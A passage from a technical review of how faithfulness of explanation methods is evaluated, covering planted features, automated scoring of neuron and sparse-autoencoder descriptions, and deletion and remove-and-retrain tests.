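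Two-part models like those in ERASER, which classify a review from a few selected words, did much better. With one exception, they selected articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review carried information. The models still selected mostly articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and missed some from the informative half, so a user would have learned that articles mattered but not which ones.

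The guarantee is strongest when the labels are completely random. If 80% of the pictures kept their original label, a network with near-perfect accuracy would have to use the watermark, but it could also use the bird. Zhou and colleagues calculate that any heatmap with between 70% and 100% of its weight on the watermark would be acceptable in that case. The reference therefore becomes less exact as the task becomes more natural. Even with random labels, the reference specifies where the weight should fall but not how much the output would change for a given picture.

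### Removable parts and hand-built networks

An alternative is to leave open which features the model learns and then measure the effect of each one, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did in *FunnyBirds* (2023). They rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render the same picture without the beak, for example, and record how much the network's score for the species falls. Repeating this for all five parts ranks them by their effect on the score for that picture, and they compare this ranking with the one implied by the explanation.

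This reference is causal and applies to single pictures, so it avoids both objections to the caption experiment. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so that a bird without a beak would not be an off-distribution input. The test therefore applies only to networks trained on such pictures. Removing parts one at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one may have no effect, making both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the parts as if the network processed each one separately.

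In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, all of the methods were weak at ranking the parts, although they tended to identify the important areas. How the methods ranked against each other also changed from one network to another.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) went further and set the weights of small networks by hand, so the mechanism is known without any measurement. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a switch cancels the effect of a second input, and in a third, a switch changes how much the second input counts. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same data. On the weighted sum, six of seven explanation methods had no error for the hand-built network, and all seven had errors of at most 0.006 for the trained one.

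The results were less clear for the networks with switches. The table gives the mean squared error of two methods. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, and Shapley value sampling tries many combinations of inputs.

| Network | Explanation method | Error, hand-built | Error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch cancels an input | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
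| Switch cancels an input | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Switch changes an input's weight | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Switch changes an input's weight | Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Each method is clearly better on one of the hand-built networks, but on the trained networks the methods differ little compared with the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built cancelling network creates an unusual difficulty because it sets gradients to zero, whereas a trained network may spread the same behaviour over many neurons. They also warn that a trained network may not have learned exactly the rule behind the data. An error of 0.084 could then come partly from the explanation and partly from the network, and this test can't separate the two.

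Their experiment with a language model has the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and measured how much of each explanation's weight fell on that word. For the version that responded more reliably, removing words one at a time scored a perfect 1.0 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.04. For the other version, no method scored above 0.08. The methods may have failed, or the trigger may have had less control over the output. The five methods ranked in the same order for both versions, which is some evidence that rankings can hold across models.

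Even when the mechanism is known, the correct explanation depends partly on how importance is defined. Lee and colleagues derive the correct scores by setting inputs to a neutral value, usually zero, and measuring the change in output. A method that defines importance differently can have a large error by this standard without being wrong about the network.

### Do the results carry over to natural data?

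The choice of definition matters even more in XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial tables that Liu, Khandagale and colleagues introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). Liu and colleagues specify the distribution of the data, which lets them calculate Shapley values exactly. A Shapley value is a feature's contribution to the output, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Calculating it requires knowing the probable values of the features missing from each combination, and real datasets rarely contain enough rows to estimate them.

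One way to fill in the missing features is to use the values that usually accompany the features still present. The other ignores correlations between features. Liu and colleagues note that the first can assign importance to features the model never uses if they correlate with ones it does. In the bar network, even an exact reference explanation computed this way would assign some importance to colour, and so would be wrong about what drives the output. Liu and colleagues recommend the second way for questions about the model, such as why it denied a loan.

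They also modelled an artificial dataset on real measurements of wine. A method called SHAPR had the highest correlation with the exact Shapley values, at 0.945, but it is designed to approximate those values. On another metric, computed by retraining the model after removing the highest-ranked features, SHAPR came last with 0.549, below the 0.698 for random explanations. In other experiments, most methods became less accurate as the features became more correlated. Natural features are often correlated, so a ranking of methods obtained with independent features may not hold for natural ones.

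Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 schemes that create artificial ground truth for explanations of image classifiers. Only FunnyBirds obtains its ground truth by intervening on the images. Most of the others treat the object or pattern that defines the class as the correct explanation, which assumes that the model uses it. The schemes disagree about which explanation method is best. Some disagreement is expected, since they tested different methods on different networks, but it means that nobody can tell from this literature which method is best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noted that some methods never came first in any study.

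Defenders of planted features can reply that realism is of little use if nobody knows the right answer. Liu and colleagues concede that artificial data almost certainly differ from real data, but accept this in exchange for a ground truth. Lee and colleagues compare their networks to unit tests in software, which check one behaviour at a time. One of these tests exposed a fault in a popular software library, whose version of the explanation method DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network with deliberately irrelevant inputs. The error fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected how the library applied the method. On natural data, they could easily have attributed the strange explanations to the model's behaviour.

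This is a good argument for using the tests to find faults, but a weaker one for using them to rank methods. If a heatmap method misses a watermark that almost completely determines a network's output, we have little reason to trust it with a subtler cue. A method that finds the watermark may still fail when a network combines dozens of correlated cues, or when the important cue is hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining the model they care about, developers should train another one that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that their chosen method finds it. Developers can do this with their own data and type of network, so they rely less on results generalizing from other settings. But they still have to choose which feature to plant, and they can't plant artefacts they haven't thought of, which are the ones they most need to find. Zhou and colleagues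 also varied how visible the alterations were, and none of the five heatmap methods was reliable on the faint ones.

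## Scoring descriptions of neurons by how well they predict activations

Developers can also examine a model's internal parts for things they hadn't thought of, instead of planting a feature. A neuron is a small unit of a language model that computes a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If a neuron's activations are high on dates and close to zero elsewhere, "dates" is a natural description of it. Researchers usually score such a description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

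Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few items from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the layer's list of activations, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z is the activation of one feature. For any token, nearly all the z values are zero. Some autoencoders have more than 100,000 features, too many to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions.

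### Describe, predict, correlate

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, which number 307,200 according to OpenAI's summary. GPT-4 received passages of text and a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short description. A second model, given the description but not the activations, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

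Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The table shows invented activations for two short passages.

| Token | We | opened | in | 2000 | We | closed | in | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On the first passage alone, the score is 1.0, since the difference between 8 and 10 doesn't affect the correlation. On both passages together, it is 0.65. The score therefore depends on whether the sample includes "2001".

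The sample usually won't contain "2001". It consists of ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that a half-wrong description can easily get a perfect score.

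Later scores replace the predicted numbers with yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two that are now common. In detection, a model uses the description to judge whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing cost an estimated $676 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 for the cheapest version of the original procedure with the same model. Its scores also matched human ratings of the descriptions somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.60).

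The mix of passages in the sample still matters. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the test for each feature has ten random passages and four on which the feature is active. If the feature was inactive on all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. For example, scores rise when a more capable model writes the descriptions and can fall when a smaller model judges them.

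These scores compare a description with the explained model's own activations, which are a better reference than the words an annotator underlined. But they only test whether the description predicts when a neuron activates. A neuron might activate on every date and have no influence on what the model writes. *NeuronScope* (2026) still calls the correlation between predicted and real activations "faithfulness".

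### One description, two tests

Huang and colleagues tested the OpenAI descriptions in two ways. The first, an observational test, treats each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment, had scores of at least 0.8, and the researchers tested 300 of them. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

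On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the descriptions. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore far better than random ones, but much worse than scores above 0.8 suggest. Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but this isn't strong evidence about scores in general, because all 300 had original scores in a narrow range at the top.

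Some of the errors were systematic. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but the neuron responded about as strongly to major ones. Another neuron had the description "days of the week", but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to activate on days without "on" before them. A sample of ordinary text might contain enough phrases like "on Wednesday" to hide both errors.

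Vague wording may cause other errors. More than 30% of the descriptions contain "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza. The score then depends partly on how the judging model interprets the phrase.

The second test intervenes on the neurons. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the second prompt but replace a neuron's activation with its value from the first. If the neuron represents the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. They count how often the expected change occurs over 256 pairs of prompts.

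They found no task in which swapping a single neuron had such an effect, so they also swapped groups of neurons. For each group, they chose the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions fitted a concept such as numbers or locations. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations were highest on the relevant tokens and low on the other tokens in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

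That third group complicates the case against observational evidence. The researchers chose it from activations alone, without interventions, and it had large effects, although choosing it on the test prompts themselves gave it an advantage. Still, the poor results for GPT-4's descriptions can't be due only to their reliance on activations. The descriptions were also inaccurate about when the neurons activate, and the score didn't reveal this.

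A failed swap also doesn't prove that a description is false. The model may represent a year across hundreds of neurons, so that changing one has no visible effect, or it may use the neuron in some other task. Huang and colleagues concede that the neuron may be used in another task, but argue that each task where the swap fails should lower our confidence in the description. They also expected their results to need checking on newer architectures, since GPT-2 XL dates from 2019.

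### Models that have learned nothing

Another check is to see what scores the procedure gives when there is nothing learned to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, while others had random embeddings too. They also used the models as they were before training.

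For each autoencoder, a Llama model described 100 features and did the fuzzing test. The score was the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The score did fall to about 0.5 in a control where the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

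Descriptions may score well on random networks because a network with random weights still responds to a word like "small" in much the same way whenever it appears. One autoencoder feature from such a network was active on "small" in all of its top examples. A description that mentions the word is true and can predict this feature well. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned in training, even if the descriptions are correct.

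This failure is weaker than that of a heatmap method whose output stays the same with randomised weights, because here the features and their descriptions can change completely while the average score stays similar. A measure of how many different tokens activate each feature did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had high scores. In random models, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens.

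Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they note that they used only one family of models and one text dataset. They add that one could argue that a random network performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder describes correctly. Earlier, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that the scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since the gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models and narrower for the largest.

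Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version they fixed its directions at random values, in another they fixed the patterns that activate its features at random values, and in a third they let the directions move only slightly from a random start. They trained the rest as usual. Descriptions of the restricted autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

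They came equally close on causal editing, a test of whether changing a feature changes one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). So an evaluation that intervenes on the model can still fail to detect a poor autoencoder, possibly because the unrestricted parts can learn to use random directions well. If so, a successful edit would be evidence of what that direction does to the output, but poor evidence that the model itself uses it as a unit.

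### Scoring a description by the output

To test what a feature does, researchers can amplify it and compare the resulting text with the description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) fixed a feature's activation at a high value and had models continue short openings such as "I think". They produced two more sets of texts by amplifying two random features. A judge model then picked the set that best matched the first feature's description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

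They compared this with a test of inputs, in which a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passes if the first five have the higher mean activation. This is lenient, because the description "food" would pass for a feature that responds only to "lobster" if just one of the five food sentences mentioned lobster.

The usual descriptions, based on the passages with the highest activations, generally did best on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 features, they passed the output test 49% of the time, while descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely passed about 55% to 57% of the time. The gap is modest, and 49% is well above chance, so a description of when a feature activates carries some information about its effect. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.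 For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, a combination that fits phrases like "trade war" or "bidding war".

The intervention may make the model write text that it would never produce in normal use, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the feature's activation at every token, whereas a feature is normally inactive on almost all of them. They tried to limit this by controlling how much the amplification changed the model's next-word probabilities. They describe the output test as fairly noisy, and it also can't properly assess features that are hard to express in words, such as a feature for a token's position in the text.

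### How the two kinds of score relate

Testing descriptions on inputs, which takes less compute, would be enough if features with good input scores also had good output scores. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative relation between fuzzing scores and a score based on interventions. They used a description of each feature's inputs for fuzzing and a description of its outputs for the intervention test. The result suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe can have effects that are easy to describe, but it doesn't show that better input descriptions are worse at predicting effects.

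Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole autoencoders instead of single features. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, and measured both how well descriptions predicted activations and how well the features could steer the model towards a concept while keeping its text fluent and relevant. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with better descriptions was also better for steering. When they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering worked much better, but the correlation disappeared.

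*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at what the two descriptions of a feature have in common, using an agent that writes and tests both. The input test includes near misses that should not activate the feature, which addresses one of the problems with the original score. Both descriptions passed for 215 features, and the researchers then sorted these pairs by meaning with help from a language model.

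| Relation between input and output | Share of features | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

An input description thus usually hints at the effect without stating it. Someone who amplified the tourism feature to get more text about tourism might be satisfied with a list of resorts, but someone who amplified the "progress" feature to get text about progress would get British English. The agent also writes a sentence connecting input and output, and a language model rates whether the connection is coherent. That rating measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a connection can be real without making sense to a reader.

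*SAEExplainer* (2026) also reports separate input and output scores. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find useful features, scores activation and steering separately because some features correlate with a concept but can't be used to control it.

A feature's activations and effects can also agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features of a driving model responded. Amplifying the features that responded most tended to change the car's braking in the expected direction. Agreement may be easier to find in a driving model than in a language model, because a driving model has few possible outputs and a red light has an obvious consequence. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a feature's activations and effects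 are generally unrelated.

### What activation scores are good for

Some uses depend only on when a feature activates, not on whether it affects the model's answer. A company that wants an alert whenever a prompt mentions explosives needs a feature that is active on those prompts and on few others. The company would still want the kind of test that Huang and colleagues ran, with many near misses, such as prompts about fireworks, because a sample of top-activating and random text would contain few of them.

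The scores are also a reasonable measure of how coherent a feature looks to people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with people's accuracy at picking out the passage that didn't belong among examples of a feature. Activation scores also take less compute than interventions, so researchers can use them to discard bad descriptions and choose candidates for interventions.

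A low score is not a good reason to discard a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that made the model write words related to reputation. No simple description of its inputs worked well, and its detection score was only 0.6, but one word was enough to describe its effect on the output.

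## Deleting words or pixels and measuring the change in output

Researchers can also intervene on a model's input, which doesn't require access to its internals. The most common way is to delete the words or pixels that are most important according to an explanation, and record how far the model's score for its original prediction falls. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

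### Scoring one sentence

DeYoung and colleagues define two deletion scores in ERASER, alongside their comparison with human rationales. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, r for the words that the explanation selects, and x∖r for the text without them:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the selected words lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency is low if the model stays almost as confident when given only those words, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

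Suppose the classifier gives four stars a probability of 0.80 for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and the explanation selects "excellent" and "rude". If deleting those two words leaves "lobster and decor, but waiter" with a probability of 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If keeping only "Excellent rude" gives 0.65, sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

Both scores depend on how many words the explanation selects. A deletion curve avoids fixing that number by removing the words one at a time. The table continues the example with invented probabilities for two orders. The first order starts with "excellent" and "rude", and the second is its reverse.

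| Words deleted | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.36 for the first order and 0.68 for the second, and a smaller area is better. ERASER has a similar score for long documents, which averages the fall in probability after deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. Pixels can't be removed from an image, so evaluators paint them grey or black, or blur them. They also run the test in reverse, called insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first.

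Deleting random words also lowers the prediction, so a method's score means little unless it is compared with the score for random words. On ERASER's film reviews, deleting the words chosen by LIME lowered the prediction by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for words chosen by attention and 0.058 for random words.

A deletion score has a better reference than an annotator's underlining or a second explanation, because it comes from changing the input and running the explained model. It also applies to single examples. Abraham and colleagues listed ERASER among the works that compare methods without any ground truth, which is unfair to its deletion scores because the evaluator knows exactly what the model outputs when the words are gone. It is harder to know why the output changed.

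### Damage or missing information

A review with missing words or a photograph with grey patches is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The damage itself may lower the model's confidence, as with the broken grammar left by deleting "lobster".

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

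Deleting features can make a bad explanation look good if the model isn't retrained on the altered data. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

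### Retraining after removal

For each explanation method, the ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If the method has found the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate. Testing 18 methods and variants on three image collections took 540 altered datasets.

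Three popular methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. All three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks other than the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a network recognises a bird species only by a watermark, although the bird itself would be enough. A correct heatmap highlights the watermark. When the watermark is removed, a new network learns to use the bird, so accuracy stays high and the correct heatmap gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020)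 describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset, whereas deletion without retraining measures the particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method's heatmaps for horses follow the outline of the animal, the grey patch is shaped like a horse, and the network can use that shape to identify the class.

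The shape of the removed area affects accuracy after retraining, even when the pixels are chosen without using the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in one dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. The rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard, even though neither choice contains any information about the network.

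They then blurred existing heatmaps, which makes the removed regions more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score from a later variant, ROAD, in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. This effect may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

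### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, rejected Hooker and colleagues' reason for retraining. They argued that if a trained model's confidence falls when an evaluator replaces some words, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. They also argued that a model familiar with the damaged input would be a different model.

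Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs the model never saw in training, its output depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a mask, a placeholder that never occurred in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for that placeholder.

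I find their reason more convincing than the one they reject, but both are reasons to make the damaged inputs familiar to the model.

Hase and colleagues do this without a second model. They train on each text along with a copy that has the same label but most of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points.

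The special training also changed the deletion scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random search that tries many selections of words and keeps the best scored 0.56 for comprehensiveness on ordinary models and 0.32 on specially trained ones. LIME scored 0.52 and 0.36, so it was behind random search on ordinary models but ahead on specially trained ones, though both gaps are small relative to the uncertainty. Hase and colleagues suggest that high scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs because more selections of words push the model's confidence to an extreme.

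### Training the model to accept gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this repair to any amount of deletion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model originally trained on text with masked words, leaving half of each batch intact and masking between 0 and 100% of the words in the other half. Average performance on intact texts across 16 datasets did not fall. A statistical test on the model's internal activations flagged masked texts as unusual much more often after ordinary fine-tuning than after theirs. They acknowledge that passing such a test doesn't prove that an input resembles the training data.

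If a model is trained on text with missing words, the evaluator can test deletions on the same model that people will use. Hesse and colleagues used the same idea when they trained on images of birds with missing parts. This approach requires control over the training, so it doesn't help with a finished model. The training may also change what needs explaining, since learning from text with missing words favors relying on several cues instead of one.

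In Madsen and colleagues' tests, methods that measure importance by masking words performed best. On short film-review sentences, the area between a method's curve and the random curve was 51.6 for masking one word at a time and 12.2 for gradients. Part of this gap arises because the masking method distinguished words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, and the gradient method didn't. The score is also computed by masking words, so it favours methods that do the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that a method that sets parts of the input to zero should in theory be unbeatable on deletion tests that record the change in probability. Rawal and colleagues go further, arguing that scores based on perturbing inputs may simply encode a preference for particular explanation methods.

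*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model for evaluation after normal training. This works for finished models, but the objection to ROAR still applies because the evaluator scores a modified model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) argues that anyone auditing a deployed model needs to test it unmodified.

### Filling the gaps

Another fix is to replace the deleted words with new ones, without changing the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained language models as editors to do this. They mask the 10% of words that an explanation method ranks as most important, and the editor fills the gaps with words meant to change the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. They consider the best explanation method to be the one that needs the least masking to change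 the prediction.

They checked how natural the edited texts were for Gemma-2b, a small language model, counting a text as off-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For a general-purpose version of the model, 97% or more of the texts with words replaced by a placeholder for unknown words were off-distribution, compared with 20 to 81% of those with words erased and 1 to 11% of the editors' texts. For a version fine-tuned on the task, the figure was below 3% for every kind of replacement, but this may only mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising odd text.

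With the general-purpose version, the three editors ranked explanation methods similarly, while rankings from the cruder replacements agreed poorly. But the editors were trained the same way, so they could share an error.

An editor that tries to change the prediction can also make the wrong word look important. If an explanation highlights "and" in the lobster review, the editor can write "Excellent lobster, terrible decor, but rude waiter." The rating may well fall, even though "and" contributed nothing to it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh themselves warn that an editor might exploit the model's shortcuts.

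A neutral filler has the opposite problem, because it can restore what the evaluator removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, but when the evaluator removes that snow, an image generator fills the gap with more. The prediction stays the same, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

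Picard and colleagues propose a replacement for deleted pixels that depends on the model but not on the image being explained. They search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's output to zero, and use its pixels to fill the gaps. This assumes that zero activation means no information. In their tests, this replacement removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

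### How much the choice of replacement matters

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 explanation methods with 11 ways of replacing the deleted pixels, including black, the average colour, blur and noise. For two kinds of network, the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly depending on the replacement used.

Even with a linear model, the choice of perturbation can change which input looks more important. For f = 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, setting a to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting b to zero changes it by 1, so b looks more important. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a looks more important. Setting inputs to zero therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, while adding noise favours the gradient alone. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two perturbations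 measure different effects.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. The test starts with a blank image, so on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. The methods that did well were those that quickly made the image resemble the training data.

Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting words with replacing them on seven language models and four tasks. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words drawn from other texts. They scored each explanation by its win rate, the share of 50 random selections of the same size that preserved the prediction less well than the explanation's selection did. The table shows three of their results for attention.

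| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Changing the replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Large gaps were unusual, and on short texts where deletion gave the higher score, the median gap was under two points. The replacement texts are hardly natural either. One example turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". The comparison therefore shows that two ways of damaging a text can give different results, but it doesn't establish which result is right.

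Comparing methods with random selections is useful whatever the replacement. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, although most of these had win rates between 40 and 50%. A raw comprehensiveness score would not have shown this, because deleting almost anything lowers the model's confidence.

Some recent papers report results for several replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) runs its test first with the average colour and then with blurred pixels, and its method beats an earlier one both times. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred images. This is less informative than reporting them separately, because a method that comes first with one replacement and last with another can end up in the middle. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the same two methods did best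 with every replacement, but which of the two came first depended on the replacement.

Scores also need correcting before they can be compared between models, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) rescales each score to allow for this. If 0.36 and 0.68 were the smallest and largest areas possible for the lobster review, an area of 0.44 would be a quarter of the way from best to worst. Finding those limits exactly would mean trying all 5,040 orders of seven words, and the number of orders grows rapidly with length. Rescaling also doesn't solve the off-distribution problem, because it treats every fall in confidence alike.

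### Concepts have no fixed location

Only something with a location, such as a word or a patch of pixels, can be deleted, and many concepts have no location. "We had to ask three times for the bill" criticises the service, but no single word in it does. Concepts can also share a word, so deleting "excellent" from the lobster review removes praise of both the food and the decor. A writer's politeness or dialect can affect nearly every word, and deleting all of those words would leave almost no text to classify.

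Even when a concept is easy to find, deletion can only remove mentions of it. Without "but rude waiter", the review no longer mentions the service, so the change in the prediction is the effect of criticising the service compared with not mentioning it. Deleting every adjective, as Feder, Oved and colleagues did in one of the CausaLM experiments, removes words throughout a text but has the same limitation. To find out what the classifier would have predicted for a good waiter, the evaluator has to replace "rude" with a word like "charming".

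## Counterfactual texts made by templates and word swaps

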